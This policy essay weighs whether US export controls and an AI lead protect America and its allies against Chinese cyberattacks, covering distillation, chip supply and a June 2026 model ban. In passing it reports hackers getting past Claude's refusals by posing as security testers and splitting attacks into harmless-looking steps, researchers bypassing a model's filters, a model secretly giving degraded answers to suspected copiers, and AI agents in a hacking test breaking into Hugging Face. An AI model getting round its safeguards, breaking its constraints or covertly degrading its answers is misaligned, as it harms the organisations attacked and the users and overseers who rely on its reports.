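In February 2024 CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI warned that Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations. It had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. The group often gets in through a flaw in a router or firewall, and a patch might have kept it out. It then steals administrators' passwords and moves around with tools already on the system, a method known as living off the land. Because it uses little or no malicious software, antivirus programs have little to detect, and its activity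 looks much like an administrator's normal work.

The hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone companies to spy on communications. Cisco, which made many of the routers involved, reported in February 2025 that the hackers had used genuine login details to get into its devices in almost every case it had investigated. In one case, they had probably used a flaw that had been public since 2018. In August 2025, American and allied agencies put more emphasis than Cisco had on known flaws in routers and other network equipment, but said they had not seen the group use any zero-days, which are flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet know about.

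An AI that finds unknown flaws would have done little to prevent such break-ins, and patching later does not remove an intruder who already has passwords. Two-factor authentication, stricter limits on what each account may do, and detailed logs help more. Anthropic recommends several of these basic measures because they work even when a patch comes late.

A better model could still help here by searching logs for odd behavior from an administrator's account, or by carrying out a practice attack with a stolen password. So a lead may also matter after a break-in, but the defender then has to keep using the model to watch the network, rather than finish a set of repairs before a deadline.

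### American defences and the value of extra months

In *The Cyber Gap* (September 2026), Ferren and colleagues conclude that the United States has not met the Chinese threat. They blame poorly secured products, too little investment in modernising infrastructure, and unsteady government policy. American cyber operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns but have not seriously weakened China's ability to run them. They write that the United States leads in AI "only by months".

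They want the government to hold technology companies liable for insecure products and to enforce minimum security standards in critical industries. They argue that none of this can work unless the government first rebuilds its capacity to carry it out. Even if it did everything they recommend, determined Chinese hackers would still get in sometimes. But attacks would take more resources, and one break-in would be less likely to spread to thousands of other victims.

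McGuire could accept this diagnosis and reply that weak defenders need more time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations to the project only in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. If the lead had ended seven months after the project's April launch, these organisations would have had about five months to prepare, which is less time than it takes to pass new laws, train staff or replace equipment.

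Extra months of lead are worth having if people use them for repairs. At the recent pace of about 100 patches a month, an 18-month lead would have given open-source maintainers time for about 1,100 more patches than a seven-month lead. In early November, nearly 4,500 reported flaws had no known patch, though some of these reports are false alarms or duplicates. If maintainers had enough help to work three times as fast, they could produce the same 1,100 patches in under four months. Many local water utilities would need outside help to install them.

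## Whether the lead can be kept from leaking, and lengthened by export controls

A lead gives hospitals and software maintainers extra months only if Chinese hackers have to wait for a Chinese model. McGuire's fourth premise is that they cannot get the ability sooner by another route. Possible routes include using the American model or stealing its weights. Chinese companies might also train their own models on its answers, read the research behind it, or learn from its release that a method works. The fifth premise is that export controls can lengthen the wait.

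### Chinese hackers who used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

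Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The hackers got around this by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests and by splitting each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

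Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers down. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a congressional advisory commission that nothing about the attacks was sophisticated. The hackers used ordinary tools, but AI let them try many approaches.

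The American lead did not hold these hackers back, because they were using an American model. Anthropic could at least ban their accounts, which it did over the following ten days.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that used Claude against about fifty organisations. Two members were undergraduates, one of them interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group had Claude take apart the software of network and security devices, guess where it might be flawed, write exploits and test them on copies in a lab. One of these searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also tried to break into such devices at government organisations around the world. Anthropic does not attribute the group to the Chinese government, although some of the material it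 gathered matched the priorities of state intelligence.

So some Chinese hackers have already used an American model to find unknown flaws, as McGuire fears. But Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, Mythos and Fable. Fable is its best public model and has stricter filters. Either the restrictions work or Anthropic missed some hacking. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, but never reached it.

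That group did steal access keys belonging to an AI company's customers. A stolen key lets a hacker use a model in the customer's name and at the customer's expense, so identity checks do little to stop this. Anthropic says hackers also look for restricted models through companies that test AI and through trusted access programmes. Giving the best model to thousands of hospitals and water utilities would speed up repairs, but it would also create thousands of accounts for hackers to steal.

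### Copying a model through its answers

Hackers who use Claude directly can quickly lose access, but a Chinese company that distills Claude, copying its abilities into its own model, keeps those abilities. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that distillation is common because it produces small models that are cheaper to run. American companies object to rivals secretly distilling their models.

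Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of industrial-scale copying*.

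In June Anthropic accused the technology company Alibaba of a further 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, as reported by Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September Anthropic had much higher figures:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
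| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Alibaba added an instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then trained its Qwen models on that reasoning. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. It did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

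Z.ai tried to copy hacking skills in particular. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it turned known vulnerabilities into hacking challenges and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's filters made this so unproductive that Z.ai switched to another American company's best model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic says Z.ai's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. One company's strict filters therefore do little to protect the American lead if a competitor's model is nearly as good and easier to copy. In tests by Heldt and colleagues, GLM-5.3 was almost as good at attack as Anthropic's Opus 5, but it is unknown how much of that ability came from distillation.

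Anthropic's research suggests that a model distilled from another can gain hacking ability even from exchanges that have little to do with hacking, because its general reasoning improves. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). If so, it is puzzling that distillation copied Fable's general ability much better than its skill at building exploits, where Kimi K3 did worst.

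#### What the accused say

China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations, saying they "lack any actual evidence", and adds that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry also points out that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones. That could mean that Chinese companies do their own research, but successful distillation would also produce short gaps.

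Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of Claude's answers. A commentary from Fudan University interprets an April White House memo on distillation as a sign of American unease about Chinese AI, especially open models.

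Anthropic's evidence comes largely from account records that outsiders cannot inspect. Even if its counts are right, they don't show how much the copying helped. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and Moonshot used some of its exchanges to answer customers' questions. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and does not fully explain China's progress. Chan points to innovations in Chinese companies' published research, many of which make models cheaper to train or run.

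#### Stopping it

Lohn is unsure whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage cover distillation, and according to Osmonbekov (2026), export controls did not cover it in June 2026. To prevent distillation, Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning and makes some users prove their identity. But when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to another pool.

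Keeping a model from the public protects it better against distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests of attacks on small company networks about four and a half months after Mythos 5 came out. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, may have learned from other American models or needed little help.

### Stolen weights and stolen lists of flaws

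If Chinese spies stole a model's weights, they would have the same model as American defenders and could remove its safeguards. Lohn thinks China now has more reason to steal models, partly because it cannot find out what Mythos can do without stealing it. Many AI companies are young, have little experience with skilled spies, and make their money by giving huge numbers of people access to their technology.

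In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) add that models sit in private companies' networked data centres, which are easier to break into than the government facilities that hold nuclear secrets. They mention at least one known theft of data from a major AI company. Neither they nor Lohn describes a theft of a frontier model's weights, but a company might not notice one, or might keep it secret.

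A spy could also steal Anthropic's list of unpatched flaws and exploit them without the model until developers fixed them. A lead in finding flaws therefore creates a new target when repairs fall far behind. Published patches also help attackers, and Lohn warns that an American lead in finding and fixing flaws "could inadvertently hand a deluge of intrusion tools to our adversaries".

Lohn wants AI developers to meet mandatory security standards, and wants Congress to demand assurances that they can protect their technology before it gives them public support.

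### Whether running faster pulls rivals along

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design that today's language models use, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. American companies can also learn from Chinese ones. After DeepSeek released its R1 model, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built it.

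Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was OpenAI's first reasoning model, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, so competitors knew where to put their effort. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, four months later.

Arbel and Tokson also give two counterexamples, stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips. Countries have kept their leads in both for decades. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and skills that engineers learn on the job. Knowledge about AI spreads more easily, through papers, public access to models and researchers who change employers.

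Their argument gives good reason to think that faster American progress speeds up Chinese progress, but that doesn't mean the gap will close. If Chinese companies always need five months to copy an American advance, the lead stays at five months however fast American companies move. AISI's results look roughly like this, with the gap holding at four to seven months while models on both sides improved quickly. In that case, faster American progress gives defenders more flaws to fix and no extra time to fix them.

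This argument is weaker against McGuire's plan than it would be against a plan to speed up American labs, because McGuire's plan mainly withholds chips and the machines that make them. Arbel and Tokson give lithography as an example of a lasting lead, and they accept that policymakers may be right to seek one in AI through chip design, lithography, data centres and power. How far AI progress depends on chips remains an open question.

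### How short of chips China is

Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He added that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that companies made far more of them.

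Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and will have that of 141,000 by early 2028. It is about 7% as powerful as the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026).

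China cannot easily make up the difference with its own chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, so it would still produce about a hundred times as much in total. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

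Money is another constraint on China. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion on AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. So China would probably have less computing power than the US even without export controls.

#### Rented chips

Chinese companies have also used American chips in other countries. Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. American law allowed this because it covered sales of chips but not remote use. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). McGuire had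 asked for controls on this kind of remote access.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that happened to every Chinese company, and each release still brought as much progress as before, China would advance half as fast as the United States. A seven-month lead would then grow by half a month every month. After 22 months, in autumn 2028, it would be 18 months.

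This case is optimistic about the controls, because Moonshot has an interest in making them sound harmful and the companies could make each release a bigger improvement. Even so, defenders would have a lead over the next few Chinese models that is not much longer than today's. Export controls also cannot undo the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can already download.

### How many months a shortage buys

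McGuire's article does not show how it arrives at 18 months, but a rough calculation is possible. AI companies keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If the amount needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a country with *k* times less computing power reaches that ability later by

ln *k* / ln *g* years

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts *g* at about six. Anthropic cites a study estimating that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. With those numbers, China would be 16 months behind, close to McGuire's figure and within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months.

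The result depends heavily on *g*. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which cites an older estimate of three but argues that *g* is between 16 and 60 for companies that are catching up. A commenter on the post objected that the high figure comes mainly from a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had wasted computing power.

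| Computing power needed for the same ability falls each year by a factor of | Delay if China has 11 times less | Further cut in China's relative computing power needed to stretch the lead from 7 months to 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 months | 2.7 times |
| 6 | 16 months | 5.2 times |
| 16 | 10 months | 13 times |
| 60 | 7 months | 43 times |

To produce an 18-month lead, export controls would have to cut the ratio of China's computing power to America's to about a fifth of its present level, if Epoch's estimate is right. If the computing power needed to catch up falls as quickly as MIRI's higher estimate suggests, almost no realistic policy could produce that lead by limiting China's computing power.

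The formula assumes that both countries devote the same share of their computing power to their best model. The Chinese government could shorten the delay by concentrating its chips on one hacking model. The formula also assumes that Chinese companies learn of better training methods as soon as American ones do, so it understates the delay if they learn of them later.

#### Better methods or more chips

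Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave sceptics of export controls a stronger argument on 4 December 2026. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

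China has enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training keeps the chips busy 40% of the time, the Horinger data centre could finish the run in about 36 days. If Huawei's chips ran at half that efficiency, it would take about 72 days.

In May Anthropic had written that most gains in AI have historically come from using more computing power. Both statements can be true, because Kaplan was writing about recent years. But Kaplan added that compute is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers use it to try out ideas, so a company with more chips can run more experiments and find better methods sooner, as Anthropic had argued in May.

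Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make the same connection in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using a model in which investment in computing power also leads to better algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress, but it also lists computing power for experiments as one of the things that improve algorithms.

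A chip shortage would then hold China back mainly by slowing its search for better methods. But Chinese companies need fewer experiments of their own if they can copy the results of American experiments. Export controls will therefore work much better if American companies can also keep their methods secret and stop distillation, so the fifth premise depends partly on the fourth. Anthropic's estimate of 12 to 24 months assumes the United States acts on both chips and distillation. Anthropic also thinks tighter chip controls could hinder distillation, because training a model on copied answers takes computing power too.

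### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Anthropic notes that federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. That is almost 40% of Epoch's estimate of the cost of the whole Horinger data centre. Kratsios has also accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Thailand, according to Quartz (2026). Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Washington threatened sanctions.

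Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls, but it also suggests that Chinese companies badly want American chips and that stricter enforcement would hurt them. Lohn says the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has too little money, and that stopping even a small fraction of the smuggling would justify a bigger budget.

The effect of banning sales of the H200, as McGuire proposes, depends on whether China would buy it. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April that China had not yet bought any of the chips Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Lohn explains that Beijing wants to promote its own chipmakers even if that means shortages for now.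 A ban at that point would have taken little away from China, though it would have stopped China from buying the chips later if Beijing changed its mind.

Chan thinks export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry over the medium and long term. Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. The controls also limited what Nvidia could sell there, so that share doesn't mean China has plenty of chips. But Chinese factories are trying to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold in one to two years, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which Chan expects to take years to become usable.

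Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented. They can still train models on Chinese chips at a higher cost. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. China also has plenty of electricity to run less efficient chips. Chhabra told the Senate that China added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than ten times as much as the United States.

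## Whether an American lead protects allies

If export controls stretched the American lead to 18 months, a hospital in Rotterdam could benefit in three ways: its suppliers could fix flaws that an American model had found, its own staff could use the model, or American agencies could warn it of coming attacks. Only the software fixes would reach the hospital without the US government's agreement. McGuire's sixth premise, that allies share the protection, could be true of one of these benefits and false of another.

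### Repaired software

When Mozilla fixed the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had found, everyone who updated the browser got the fixes, regardless of country. Offices in Europe and Asia also depend on software from Glasswing's other early partners, much as American offices do. Allies therefore got a good part of the benefit without asking for it.

This does not help with software that only one country uses, such as a tax authority's own system or the controls of a regional power grid. Someone has to run a model on that code, and its owners may not want to share the code with an American company.

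Anthropic began to address this on 2 June 2026, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the roughly 50 already in Glasswing. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements first. The countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. But Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few attacks on systems that serve a single medium-sized country could affect nearly that many.

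### The ban of June 2026

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, had strong filters against hacking requests, while Mythos 5, released to a small number of Glasswing partners, had fewer filters.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The National Security Agency was among the users who lost access, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

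The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, allied defenders lost access to Fable 5 over something a Chinese model could already do. Anthropic was defending its own product, but others with the Amazon report can easily check its claim.

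The legal basis was narrower than the ban. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about technology reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the public evidence gives some support to the worry that this could happen, but knows of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreigner.

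British users lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, despite Britain's close alliance with the US. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that AISI had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The British government spent the weekend asking for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*.

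The order did not mention the older Mythos Preview, and some early partners kept access to it. The two that confirmed this, Cisco and Dragos, are both American (National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*). Anthropic had agreed less than two weeks before the ban to let ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, into Glasswing, but ENISA then had to wait.

Access returned in stages, starting with American institutions. On 26 June the Commerce Department let more than 100 of them use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter. The filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. Information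 Age reported that these included Australian security agencies, which had received Mythos Preview two weeks before the ban. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

### Carney's warning and Ferren's argument

The ban lasted 18 days, a small part of the four-to-seven-month preparation window. Its larger effect was to show allies that they could lose access to a model overnight.

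Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew that lesson within two days. "We will have done something wrong if we just accept this," he told reporters on 14 June, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Carney, a former central banker, compared dependence on a few AI models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis. He wanted countries to build their own models and use more suppliers. He reportedly gave the same warning to G7 leaders, who met in France that week.

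Access to more American suppliers protects allies only a little. The European Commission could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber during the ban, as a spokesman pointed out in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). But OpenAI is subject to the same government, and on 26 June, at that government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with officials. To be safe from American decisions, Canada would need models made elsewhere, and for now the strongest of those are Chinese.

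In the CFR article published during the ban, Ferren objects partly on grounds of defence, arguing that the ban took the best tool away from the people doing repairs in the months the White House had meant for that work.

The objection is also about trust. Washington wants its partners to adopt American AI and avoid China's, and Ferren doubts they will if the government can cut them off without warning. Developers can damage trust too. The day before the ban, Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 was secretly giving worse answers to users suspected of trying to copy it. A hospital could hardly rely on an AI security check that might be weaker than it appeared.

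Allies that distrust Washington still lack a better AI supplier, and so far they have mostly hedged against relying on the US rather than broken with it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defence think tank, describes a group of companies planning a "fully sovereign" British frontier model and a European Commission package to reduce dependence on foreign technology. It also notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Some of these projects predate the ban, so it can't have caused all of them. But in late June, with the ban still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains.

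### What allies still get

Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, reported that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after its release. The ban accounts for less than three weeks of that wait. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, so long delays are not inevitable.

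A three-month delay in getting access matters when a Chinese model catches up so soon. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests of attacks on small company networks, came out on 23 October. By then ENISA had had Mythos 5 for about six weeks, while an American partner that got it on the first day and lost it for two weeks in June had had it for about seventeen.

Britain's early access to American models also became less certain. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI for testing, though similar American organisations did get it, according to a Financial Times report described in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called this "just the start of what is to come" and thought Britain could not count on AISI getting early access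 for more than another two years (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

That may be too pessimistic. In July, weeks after the ban, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together. In November, AISI published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have run without OpenAI's help. The Astra tests are better evidence of access than the joint test, because Moonshot was already offering Kimi K3 to the public. They suggest that an ally's access varies by company and by release.

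Shared warnings have been steadier. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies published their warning to business leaders on 22 June, ten days into the ban. Officials from the National Security Agency and CISA signed it alongside their British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand colleagues. They urged organisations to disconnect systems that need not be online, patch faster, replace unsupported software, restrict who can log in to critical systems, and rehearse their response to a break-in. The agencies admit that none of this advice is new, and a company can follow all of it without a frontier model.

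They also told defenders to use AI, while the American government was keeping two of the strongest models from four of the five countries.

Such warnings depend on American goodwill but not much on an American lead. A Dutch utility would find the FBI's October advisory on Chinese hackers just as useful if Chinese and American models were equally capable. A lead could improve warnings if testers used the newest model to learn what attackers would be able to do in six months, and then told allies. But in June Anthropic promised to share its reports on hackers with the American government before publishing them, and to join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. Allies might have to wait for that government to pass the information on.

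### The case for restriction

American officials had better reasons for caution than the Amazon report. Ferren mentions reports that unauthorised people had got into restricted models. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

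More partners also mean more accounts to steal. Suppose hackers have a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of stealing access from any one partner, independently of the others. With *n* partners over *t* months, the chance that they succeed at least once is

1 − 0.999^(*nt*)

Over seven months that comes to 30% with 50 partners and 75% with 200. The monthly figure is invented, but the risk grows quickly for any plausible figure. The developer can close a stolen account, but a thief might find a valuable zero-day within a few days.

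By this arithmetic, though, 150 more American partners add as much risk as 150 foreign ones with equally good security, so it supports strict security requirements rather than a rule about nationality. The US government can more easily vet and prosecute companies at home, which is a reason to check foreign ones more carefully. The South Korean case might justify removing one company, but it is little evidence against British or Australian intelligence agencies, with which the United States already shares secrets.

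A short, blunt ban can also be reasonable when officials do not yet know how serious a bypass is. If hackers really had unlocked Mythos-level skill in a public model, losing the model for two weeks would have done little harm by comparison. Ferren would accept some leakage for the sake of wider access, but that is worthwhile only where defenders repair the flaws they find quickly instead of leaving them for months.

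### An old model or a friendly leader

A comparison of two allies can test the claim that allied defence requires American leadership. The first ally can use a six-month-old model, while the second is loyal to the leading country but has no access to its models.

Both get patches for shared software. For its own systems, what matters to each ally is how long it has a given ability before its adversary does. If the adversary is *L* months behind the United States and the ally gets each American model *a* months after its release, the ally's head start is *L* − *a* months:

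| When the ally gets the model | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| After 3 months, like ENISA | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| After 6 months | −2 | 1 | 12 |
| Never, but it can download an equal Chinese model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minus sign means the adversary gets the ability first. The last row assumes Chinese companies keep publishing their weights promptly. If they stopped, an ally without access would fall behind.

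With a US lead of four to seven months, an ally given a six-month-old American model is in much the same position as an ally given none. In December 2026 that model is Mythos 5, and anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at attacking small networks, though perhaps not at building exploits. If the US had the 18-month lead McGuire wants, the ally with the old model would have a year to check its own systems, while the ally without access would have no head start. Whether Washington shares its models therefore matters more to an ally when the lead is longer.

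The ally without access would still gain something from the longer lead, because attacks using the new ability would start later and it would have more time to install the patches that American companies had produced. This benefit depends on a friendly country being ahead. If a Chinese company had reached the level of Mythos Preview first and kept the model to itself, nobody would have used it to find and fix those Firefox flaws. A lead protects shared software only if the leader publishes its repairs and stays ahead long enough for people to make and install them.

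Getting the model three months sooner helps an ally protect its own power grid or tax system as much as three more months of American lead would. Earlier access requires a decision by Washington and the company, while a longer lead requires years of export controls, some of which would make Dutch and Japanese toolmakers lose their Chinese customers. Allies that accept those losses have good reason to ask in return for guaranteed access, which the June ban showed they do not have.

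## The argument that racing raises risk

Critics of the race with China think that trying to stay ahead makes companies and governments less careful, and that this puts people in every country at risk. Even an ally that gets an American model early relies on its developer to have tested it properly.

### Being ahead without racing

Racing means hurrying, or taking less care, because of a rival, so a company can be ahead without racing. For example, a company with an 18-month lead might still test each model for as long as it thinks necessary. A company that is a year behind is racing if it skips tests to catch up.

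A country can extend its lead by speeding up its own companies or slowing down its rival's. Dropping safety rules to speed up American companies would be racing. McGuire mainly wants to slow China down by withholding chips and chipmaking machines, which doesn't require any American company to hurry. So evidence that haste is dangerous counts more against deregulation than against export controls. But export controls could increase the danger if they led China to race harder.

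The argument that racing raises risk has five steps:

1. Caution takes time.
2. A close rival makes lost time more costly.
3. Developers and governments therefore take fewer precautions.
4. Fewer precautions lead to more accidents and misuse.
5. Much of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

The argument needs its last step because companies that bore all the harm from their own mistakes would have good reason to be careful even in a race. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites this incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. The incident shows how a failure at one company can harm another, but it doesn't show that competition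 caused the failure.

### What caution costs

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the cost of the tests in recent American safety bills. Bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act call for the largest companies to check whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and to tell the government about any that can.

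Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, run similar tests on budgets that Alexander puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. Alexander assumes a large company would spend $25 million on testing and expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most about 0.1% to the training cost. People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would add more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1%.

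Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 1% increase in training costs shortens the lead by two or three days.

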